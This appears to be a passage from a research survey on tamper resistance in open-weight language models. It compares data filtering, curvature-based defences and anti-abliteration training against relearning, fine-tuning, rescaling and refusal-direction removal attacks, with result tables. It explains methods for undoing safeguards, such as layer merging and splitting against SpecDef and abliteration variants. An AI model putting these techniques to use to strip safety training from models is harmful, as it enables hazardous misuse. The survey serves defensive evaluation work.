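The researchers hoped to go further by teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the altered versions to the last phase of training. The resulting models seemed to relearn slightly more slowly, but training on the false documents often raised their scores on hazardous biology. The researchers guess that the documents still drew the models' attention to biology and helped them exploit the test.

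### Later challenges to the result

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack on released versions of many defences at up to five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. They counted the steps until a model answered 60% of unseen WMDP biology questions correctly, stopping after 510 steps. The strongly filtered model reached 60% in 126 steps.

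| Model | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining | Not tested | 126 |

Filtering still lasts longest at the highest learning rate, and at the second-highest the filtered model had not reached 60% after 510 steps. The table also shows that testing at a single learning rate can be misleading, since TAR and RepNoise seem to withstand the entire attack at the lowest rate but fail within 70 steps at the highest.

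Rosati and colleagues trained the models on 1,020 WMDP questions with their answers and tested them on another 255, whereas the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used scientific documents. A model can learn the subject more directly from questions and answers, but it also learns the quirks of the test. About 32% of the biology questions can be answered from the options alone, so a model that learned to spot all of those and guessed the rest would score about 49% without knowing any biology. It would still need some real knowledge to reach 60%, but less than that score suggests.

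The second challenge comes from *DETER*, a November study by Glarou and Jaggi (2026) that used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the pretraining text with the most medical content, then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers from PubMed. They measured resistance as the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed text, using whichever learning rate and schedule got there fastest. With filtering alone, a model with one billion weights needed only 0.10 million tokens, and larger models were no harder to retrain than smaller ones.

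Glarou and Jaggi then added a second layer of defence. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making medical text less likely. This method, called gradient ascent, usually does a lot of damage when developers apply it to a finished model, but it did little damage here.

| Method (one billion weights) | PubMed tokens to catch up | Change in general loss |
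|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Filtering single words and word fragments | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

The attack took about 20 times longer against suppression than against filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three at 113 million weights. The largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others, so the comparison across sizes isn't perfectly controlled, but the weaker setting is unlikely to have exaggerated the trend.

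### Steps and tokens as units of resistance

The two estimates of how long filtering lasts, 0.10 million and 305 million tokens, differ so widely partly because the studies measure different things. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model can answer hard questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measure how well it predicts medical text. Prediction improves as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of research papers, which takes far less text than learning the facts. The studies also differ in their subjects, filters and model sizes, and only Glarou and Jaggi tuned the attack separately for each model.

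Steps are even harder to compare than tokens. One step in the *Deep Ignorance* attack processes about 30,000 tokens, so Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million tokens would be about three such steps, and their 2.09 million about 70. A step in the attack by Rosati and colleagues processes only six questions, so their 126 steps cover about 760 questions, less than one pass through the data.

Testers can also express the size of an attack as a share of pretraining, which accounts for how much training the model originally had. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining did. Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-weight model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so its filtering failed at about 0.0005% and its suppression at about 0.01%. None of these defences comes close to forcing an attacker to train a model from scratch.

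A useful claim would therefore give the number of tokens, the kind of data, the level of ability that counts as recovery and how widely the testers searched for better attack settings. Without knowing how widely they searched, readers can't rule out that an attack took a long time only because its settings were poor.

### A guarantee against one attack or against a family

Even a perfectly reported test covers only the attacks that someone tried. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what a guarantee would have to say. Let $\tau(w; A)$ be the number of steps that attack $A$ needs, starting from the released weights $w$, to bring the harmful loss below some threshold. A guarantee against one attack is a number $B$ with

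$$B \le \tau(w; A).$$

A guarantee against a family $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks must hold for the fastest attack in it:

$$B \le \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(w; A).$$

If an attack succeeds in 126 steps, $B$ is at most 126 for any family that includes it, but if an attack fails for 10,000 steps, other attacks in the family may still succeed in fewer.

The October paper argues that filtering doesn't guarantee a minimum number of steps for an attack, because an attacker can change how fast a model learns without changing what it contains. This would apply even if the weights contained no information about the hazardous material and the attacker had to teach all of it.

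The argument uses a symmetry in the attention layers of a language model. These layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Take one of each, $q$ and $k$, so that only the product $s = qk$ affects the output. An attacker can replace $q$ with $cq$ and $k$ with $k/c$, and the model will behave exactly as before. But suppose the loss changes with $s$ at a rate $g$. A training step of size $\alpha$ now changes the enlarged query by $-\alpha g k/c$. Dividing by $c$ to return to the original scale gives

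$$\Delta q = -\frac{\alpha g k}{c^2}, \qquad \Delta k = -\alpha g q\, c^2.$$

With $c = 2$, the query learns four times more slowly and the key four times faster. The model still holds the same information, so a guarantee based on information alone would have to be the same for every value of $c$. The guaranteed number of steps could never exceed what the attacker needs at the value of $c$ where the attack is fastest.

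Learning could still be slow at every value of $c$. Rosati and colleagues rule out a general guarantee with an example in which learning takes one step. Let the input $x$ be $-1$ or $+1$, let the right answer be $x$ itself, and let the model's answer be $ax$. At $a = 0$ the model always answers 0, so its output has no information about the right answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and its gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1, where the model answers correctly for both inputs.

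The proof is sound, but the example strongly favours the attacker because the input already contains the answer, whereas a question about a pathogen doesn't contain the laboratory method. A weaker point still applies to real models. A filtered model may know enough ordinary biology to learn the missing part quickly, and measuring how much information is missing doesn't show how quickly.

### Rescaling the filtered model

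Rosati and colleagues also tried the rescaling on the released models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained the models on WMDP questions for 293 steps with three random seeds. The third column gives the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions.

| Model | Training questions right | Steps to 60% | Unseen questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 150 | 45.3% |
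| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 225 | 42.7% |

Rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no training, so a tamper test should include it. The paper also attributes the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* entirely to how the weights are scaled, but its data don't support so strong a claim. On unseen questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scores six points below the unfiltered one. With three seeds and standard deviations of up to five points, chance could explain this gap, but it could also explain a result with no gap.

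The comparison is also unfair by the paper's own standard. If a guarantee must hold for the fastest-learning version of a model, the fastest-learning filtered model should be compared with the fastest-learning unfiltered one, but the table has no unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. The team also did not repeat the original attack with scientific documents. Elsewhere, the team more cautiously limits its conclusion to these runs and says that filtering can still be useful.

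### Slowing the attack through curvature

If information can't provide a guarantee, a defender has to constrain the training itself. The most developed idea is to reshape the harmful loss $h(w)$ around the released weights so that it looks like a long, narrow valley. The steep sides force the attacker to take small steps, which make slow progress along the gently sloping floor.

Let $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest curvature of the loss, and let their ratio, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, be the condition number. If the loss is bowl-shaped and the attacker uses gradient descent with a suitable fixed step, a classical result limits the distance to the attacker's goal $w^*$ after $t$ steps:

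$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2.$$

In 100 steps, the right-hand side falls to 37% of its starting value with $\kappa = 100$, but only to 99% with $\kappa = 10{,}000$. For this reason, earlier defences were designed to make $\kappa$ as large as possible.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the inequality faces the wrong way for a defender. It limits how far from the goal the attacker can still be, so it promises a minimum of progress and allows any amount more. They derive limits in the other direction, which also depend on the size of the gradient. A short calculation shows why. On a bowl-shaped loss, one step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss by at most $\alpha\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2$. If the attacker keeps $\alpha$ below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, the range in which every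 step is sure to help, then

$$h(w) - h(w - \alpha\nabla h) \;<\; \frac{2\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}{\sigma_{\max}}.$$

The defender therefore needs a small gradient as well as high curvature. With a small gradient alone, the attacker could compensate by taking larger steps. BECON, the method from Nguyen and colleagues, trains for both. The part that reduces the gradient is nearly the same as Booster's second term, but it gives more weight to the examples that an attack would affect most. Nguyen and colleagues report good resistance to harmful fine-tuning and relearning. Their theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which real language models don't have, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee the result.

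SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues introduced in February, makes the curvature so high that ordinary training steps wreck the model, while steps small enough to be safe are too small to have any effect. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these stretches by a huge factor and inserts a new layer that cancels the change, so the model's answers stay the same. With a factor of 10,000, the relearning attack ruined Llama 3.1 8B within about ten steps at all five learning rates. Three optimisers that adapt to curvature also failed to get around the defence at high enough factors.

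The same paper proves that an attacker can undo this. The new layer is visible, so the attacker can find it and merge it back into its neighbour. Even if the defender hid it, the attacker could split every layer into $k$ layers that share the stretching. A stretch of $M$ becomes $M^{1/k}$ in each, so a factor of a billion falls to about 180 per layer with four layers. In a test with one altered layer and a factor of a billion, adding three layers let the attacker recover the hazardous knowledge in 30 steps. When SpecDef had altered every layer of a small model by a factor of ten million, the attacker needed about ten times as many weights, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

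The proof covers any defence that raises curvature through the weights, which the paper shows is the only way to raise it without limit under standard assumptions. The paper concludes that such defences can prevent accidents but can't stop a determined attacker. It also acknowledges that SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, which is a drawback even when the aim is only to prevent accidents, because developers can't adapt the model in good faith either.

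## How the choice of summary score changes the ranking

No defence has a proven guarantee against a whole family of attacks, so developers have to choose between defences by comparing test results. There is rarely an obvious winner, because different defences do better against different attacks. Testers therefore combine each defence's results into one score, and the ranking can change depending on the formula they use.

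*INSEP*, a 2026 study by Ivan Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, has the widest grid of abliteration tests so far. It tests seven defences against five attacks on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The paper publishes the harm and quality figures behind its scores, so readers can recompute the ranking with other formulas.

### The grid and its home team

INSEP is also the name of one of the seven defences, which Brugere and colleagues propose themselves. INSEP makes a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves abliteration little difference to detect. If $p$ is an activation's position along that direction, training reduces

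$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}(p) + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}(p)},$$

while other terms keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the direction separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly before training and no better than chance afterwards. Other directions still separated them, so the model could still tell which requests to refuse.

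ReFAT, ART and AMRA are also meant to stop abliteration. AMRA replaces the activations that signal refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts later layers to read them. RR, LAT and Booster were designed for other threats. The five attacks are:

- plain abliteration, which removes the refusal direction
- ACE (affine concept editing), which removes the same direction with an offset
- SOM, which removes several directions found with a clustering method called a self-organising map
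- Heretic, a program that searches for the most effective edit
- prefilling

Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each model. For plain abliteration, ACE and SOM, they also drew three samples of prompts to estimate the directions. Pairing each training run with each sample gives nine results per cell and shows whether a result depends on a lucky training run or a lucky sample of prompts.

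The set-up favours INSEP. Its training includes refusing after a compliant opening, which one of the five attacks also uses, although the test openings are different. The attackers' prompts largely overlap with its training data. The team also used the attack suite to choose that training data, whereas the rival defences mostly ran at their published settings.

INSEP's first place nevertheless looks fairly secure within this suite, although the order of the other defences is much less secure. INSEP has the highest average score without prefilling. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who estimated the direction from a separate collection of prompts reached a harm score of only 0.033 against INSEP, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues also gave five of the defences 100 tuning trials each on Qwen2.5-7B. The best rival, a version of RR, reached 0.763 on the study's main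 score, below the 0.864 that INSEP reached with default settings.

### The composite score

The study scores harm with a small StrongREJECT judge. It also measures coherence (the share of answers that are well formed), directness (the share that address the question) and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests refused). The composite score combines these with general knowledge:

$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right).$$

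Taking the lowest of the three behaviour measures prevents a model from making up for gibberish by rarely refusing. The table shows the score for Qwen2.5-7B, recomputed from the published averages. The quality factor is the product of the last two terms.

| Defence | Mean harm | Worst harm | Quality factor | Composite, mean harm | Composite, worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.94 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
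| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.94 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
| Booster | 0.382 | 0.770 | 0.89 | 0.552 | 0.205 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.83 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.95 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| RR | 0.517 | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.45 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.96 | 0.292 | 0.147 |

AMRA has the lowest mean harm, so it would rank first on harm alone, but its composite is about half of INSEP's. Only 53% of its answers address the question, and it keeps 85% of the undefended model's MMLU score, so its composite is $0.937 \times 0.527 \times 0.848 \approx 0.419$. The undefended model's composite is 0.470, higher than those of RR, AMRA and ReFAT, which is easy to miss if a paper leaves out the undefended row.

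*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), which introduced AMRA, presents the defence more favourably. Truong tuned it for two models and tested it against plain abliteration. On Llama-3-8B, the defended model retained more refusal than the undefended one, and its MMLU score fell by less than half a percentage point. But the harm to utility was already visible on Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%. None of Truong's utility tests directly measured whether the model's answers were coherent or to the point.

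Some of the difference probably comes from the settings. AMRA had no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Tuning raised its composite score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.416 to 0.743. Its results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard error of 0.197 on the untuned score. AMRA's place in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well the method could perform.

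The composite is a product of safety and capability, and it lowers a defence's score for any ability that the defence itself removes. Dahlgren and Muhamed's tamper resistance integral, also a product of safety and capability, does the same, but TamperBench's utility bound does not.

Multiplying the terms also has problems. The MMLU term isn't corrected for guessing, which alone would score 25%. After that correction, AMRA keeps about 78% of the undefended model's knowledge instead of 85%. The product also fixes how safety is traded against usefulness, and a particular developer may weigh them differently. On Mistral-7B, RR has the best worst-case composite, 0.581 against INSEP's 0.559, even though at least 38% of its answers are incoherent or evasive.

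### Average harm and worst-case harm

When the formula uses mean harm, LAT scores higher than the undefended Qwen2.5-7B (0.533 against 0.470). When it uses worst-case harm, LAT scores lower (0.114 against 0.145). About half of that deficit comes from the LAT model's slightly higher harm score under Heretic (0.862 against 0.847), and the rest comes from its worse answers.

Brugere and colleagues call the two versions breadth and exposure. Breadth is useful to a researcher who wants to know how many kinds of attack a method resists, or to a developer who expects attackers to use whatever tool they find first. Exposure matters more before an open release, because one competent attacker can find the weakest point and share the altered model with everyone else.

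The next table shows the composites averaged over the base models. Brugere and colleagues report the first three columns, and the last is recalculated from their figures.

| Defence | Mean harm | Worst harm | Mean harm, no prefilling | Mean harm, no Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.548 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.540 | 0.560 |
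| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.471 | 0.496 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.448 | 0.469 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.432 | 0.448 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.371 | 0.405 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.386 | 0.378 |

Switching from mean to worst-case harm moves AMRA from last place to third and LAT from fourth to seventh. AMRA keeps harm low under nearly every attack, so its worst case is close to its average. Its main problem is poor answers. LAT stops some attacks almost completely but fails against others, so its score falls by 58%, compared with 7% for INSEP.

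Even the worst-case column understates what an attacker could do. It reports the most harmful attack's average over seeds, but a real attacker would keep the most harmful run. It also covers only the attacks in the suite. The standard attacks read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, the position INSEP defends. When Brugere and colleagues allowed attacks on Llama-3.2-1B to use any of the last five tokens, INSEP's worst-case harm rose from about 0.15 to 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered it to 0.13.

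### Which attacks add information

Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows in general which attack configurations a stress test needs and which are redundant. Earlier papers ran too few configurations to show much about this. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the original tests of eight earlier defences and found that none included more than one attack from the abliteration family, more than four rival defences or more than five base models. Only one paper measured coherence, and none measured directness.

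The attack papers have the same gap. The survey covers seven abliteration attacks, and only SOM's developers had tested theirs on a defended model, which used RR. A defence and an attack could therefore come out in the same year without anyone testing one against the other.

The new grid shows how much the choice of attack matters. These are harm scores averaged over the base models:

| Defence | Plain abliteration | ACE | SOM | Heretic | Prefilling |
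|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 |
| RR | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 |
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 |

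A tester who ran only ACE would rank LAT first of the seven defences, while one who ran only plain abliteration would rank it sixth. Both attacks remove the same direction, and their averages differ by 0.08 or less for every row except LAT. Without LAT in the grid, a tester might reasonably have dropped one of the two attacks as redundant.

Heretic is the most harmful attack on all eight undefended models, and on most of the models defended with RR, Booster, LAT or ReFAT. It takes 4 to 21 times as long to run as plain abliteration. A tester who ran only Heretic would miss the most harmful attack on models defended with INSEP, which is most often SOM. INSEP makes the estimate that Heretic's search relies on unreliable, but its training doesn't target the local directions that SOM uses.

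Brugere and colleagues also checked whether the five attacks rank in the same order of strength across base models. They used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for LAT, 0.63 for RR and 0.62 for INSEP, but only 0.12 for ART and 0.04 for AMRA. A tester can therefore make a fair guess at which attacks will be strongest against LAT on a new model, but has to rerun the whole suite for ART or AMRA.

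These results complicate the finding by Che and colleagues that three patterns explain 89% of the variation in attack success. Attacks can give similar results overall and still give very different results for one defence, which may be the one a developer wants to use.

### Duplicates, weights and missing cells

An equally weighted average counts related attacks several times, as with TamperBench's three forms of jailbreak-tuning. Plain abliteration, ACE and SOM share one cached estimate of the refusal direction, and together they make up three fifths of the mean. Counting them as one attack does not change the ranking on Qwen2.5-7B, but it reduces LAT's lead over the undefended model from 0.063 to 0.021.

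Single columns can matter even more. ACE accounts for 62% of LAT's total reduction in harm on Qwen2.5-7B, and if ACE is left out of the average, LAT falls just below the undefended model (0.482 against 0.487). Counting the prefilling column twice would add no new information, but it would move LAT above Booster (0.581 against 0.579). The study averages more than one form of prefilling into that column, and listing them separately would have given prefilling more weight.

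Developers could deliberately exploit a ranking based on an arithmetic mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) works out that the easiest way to reach the top is to train on the tests with the largest possible gains until those gains add up to at least the gap in the average multiplied by the number of tests. To lower mean harm over five attacks by 0.1, a developer needs a total reduction of 0.5 and can get all of it from one attack. A worst-case score is harder to improve this way, because reducing the harm from one attack doesn't change the score while another remains just as harmful.

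One remedy is to give similar tests less weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, do this for tests of general ability. They compare the tests' written descriptions and give test $i$ the weight

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two descriptions and $k$ falls from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for unrelated ones. Three identical tests then get a third of a vote each. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing tests to a collection of 148 benchmarks, models moved by 0.63 places on average with this weighting and by 1.95 with equal weights.

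If the method were applied to attacks, it would probably treat ACE and plain abliteration as near-duplicates because their descriptions are so similar. That would be sensible for most of the defences but misleading for LAT. Comparing the attacks' results is a better way to identify near-duplicates, but the answer depends on which defences are in the grid.

There is also a case against removing the effect of copies. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which uses game theory to choose weights that copies can't affect, but acknowledges that the method takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a ranking which ignores copies can't give important tasks more weight. If most attackers use Heretic, a developer may well want Heretic to count for more. Stating that weight openly is clearer than letting it depend on how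 many variants someone happened to run.

Missing results also distort averages. AMRA has no result for Phi-4, because it edits three sets of weights separately and Phi-4 stores them as one. AMRA's average therefore covers seven models, while every other average covers eight. Leaving Phi-4 out of every average puts ART ahead of RR, so second place depends on a single model. AMRA would have needed a score of about 0.48 on Phi-4 to avoid last place, and it did better than that on two other models.

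Missing results also interfere with weights that correct for duplicate attacks. Suppose three near-identical attacks each have a weight of one third, and a defence has been tested against only one of them. That kind of attack then has a third of its intended influence on the defence's score. Lin and Lin found that this problem could reverse the benefit of their weighting. They fixed it by calculating each model's weights from only the tests run on that model.

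### An attack that defeats every defence

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their five attacks because they concluded that it doesn't differentiate between defences. When they tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, every defended model's harm score was within 0.07 of the undefended model's after 100 steps. Under the worst abliteration attack for each model, the scores spanned 0.83.

The contrast is real, but the range of 0.83 somewhat overstates it because it runs from the undefended model to a LAT model that refuses everything. The seven defences alone span about 0.70, or 0.65 without LAT. After fine-tuning, the seven span less than 0.09.

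The next table shows how leaving out fine-tuning changes the worst-case composite. The last column adds fine-tuning as a sixth attack and leaves the published quality figures unchanged.

| Defence | Harm, worst abliteration attack | Harm, fine-tuning | Worst-case composite, five attacks | Worst-case composite, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.286 | 0.705 | 0.644 | 0.266 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 | 0.780 | 0.258 |
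| AMRA | 0.527 | 0.716 | 0.428 | 0.257 |
| Booster | 0.701 | 0.759 | 0.281 | 0.226 |
| ReFAT | 0.637 | 0.769 | 0.337 | 0.214 |
| None | 0.832 | 0.727 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.762 | 0.584 | 0.149 |
| LAT | 0.004 | 0.790 | 0.087 | 0.018 |

INSEP loses its large lead and ends up level with RR and AMRA. But it still ranks first on the mean composite, which only falls from 0.833 to 0.737 because fine-tuning is just one of six equally weighted attacks.

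Leaving fine-tuning out is reasonable if the aim is to find the best defence against abliteration, since defences score nearly the same against fine-tuning and including it adds little to a ranking. Brugere and colleagues also state that resisting their suite doesn't make a model robust to fine-tuning. But a developer deciding whether to release the weights needs to know how much harm an attacker can do, and an attack that defeats every defence matters most for that decision. If testers drop attacks because every defence fails against them, worst-case scores will improve without any model becoming safer.

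LAT looks safest under abliteration because the model refuses everything, including harmless requests. After fine-tuning, it is the most harmful model in the table, so this refusal was easy to train away.

Testers can still learn from a devastating attack by varying its strength. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) did this for image classifiers, testing 16 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The defences had made progress on average, but in the worst case all of them did worse than random guessing. For fine-tuning, the same purpose could be served by the weakened attack that Hossain and colleagues used to tune defences, which had at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Under this attack, tuned Booster's harm score was 0.07 on Qwen3-8B and 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model, whereas the results for the two models look much alike at full strength.

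Dai and colleagues also score each defence relative to the best accuracy they think a model could reach against the same attack. This keeps hard attacks from dominating the comparison, but it can make a poor result look good. If we take RR's result on Llama-3.2-1B as the best achievable, INSEP keeps 96% as much safety after fine-tuning $(0.283/0.295)$, but even the undefended model keeps 93%. Relative scores should therefore appear beside the absolute harm score.

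### What the single number hides

The tuning trials on Qwen2.5-7B contain the clearest example of a defence that scores well despite a serious weakness. The version of RR with a composite score of 0.763 had harm scores of 0.03 or less under ACE, SOM, Heretic and prefilling, but 0.824 under plain abliteration, the simplest weight edit in the suite. Tuning measured harm only under ACE and prefilling, so the tuning score did not reflect this weakness. If the formula uses worst-case harm, the composite falls to about 0.16.

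A worst-case score would show that something is badly wrong, but only the full row of results shows that one attack is responsible and that the defence's developers have one specific failure to fix. Heretic searches over much the same kind of edits as that attack and should have been able to find one that works, so its low score here probably means its search failed.

Heatmaps can mislead in the opposite direction. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on software for attacking image classifiers, imagines a table with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker will use the third, even though the other two results may look encouraging. Goodfellow objects to tables that list many attacks as evidence of strength, and recommends taking the maximum error across attacks for each test example, much like the any-copy rate in the abliteration tests by Kuo and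 colleagues.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the same recommendation, but adds that in practice the worst single attack often comes very close to the maximum per example. It also says it is useless to report that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. That is fair if the only aim is to find which defence is stronger against someone who can run both attacks, but a developer who wants to combine two defences or repair one still needs to know which attack broke which.
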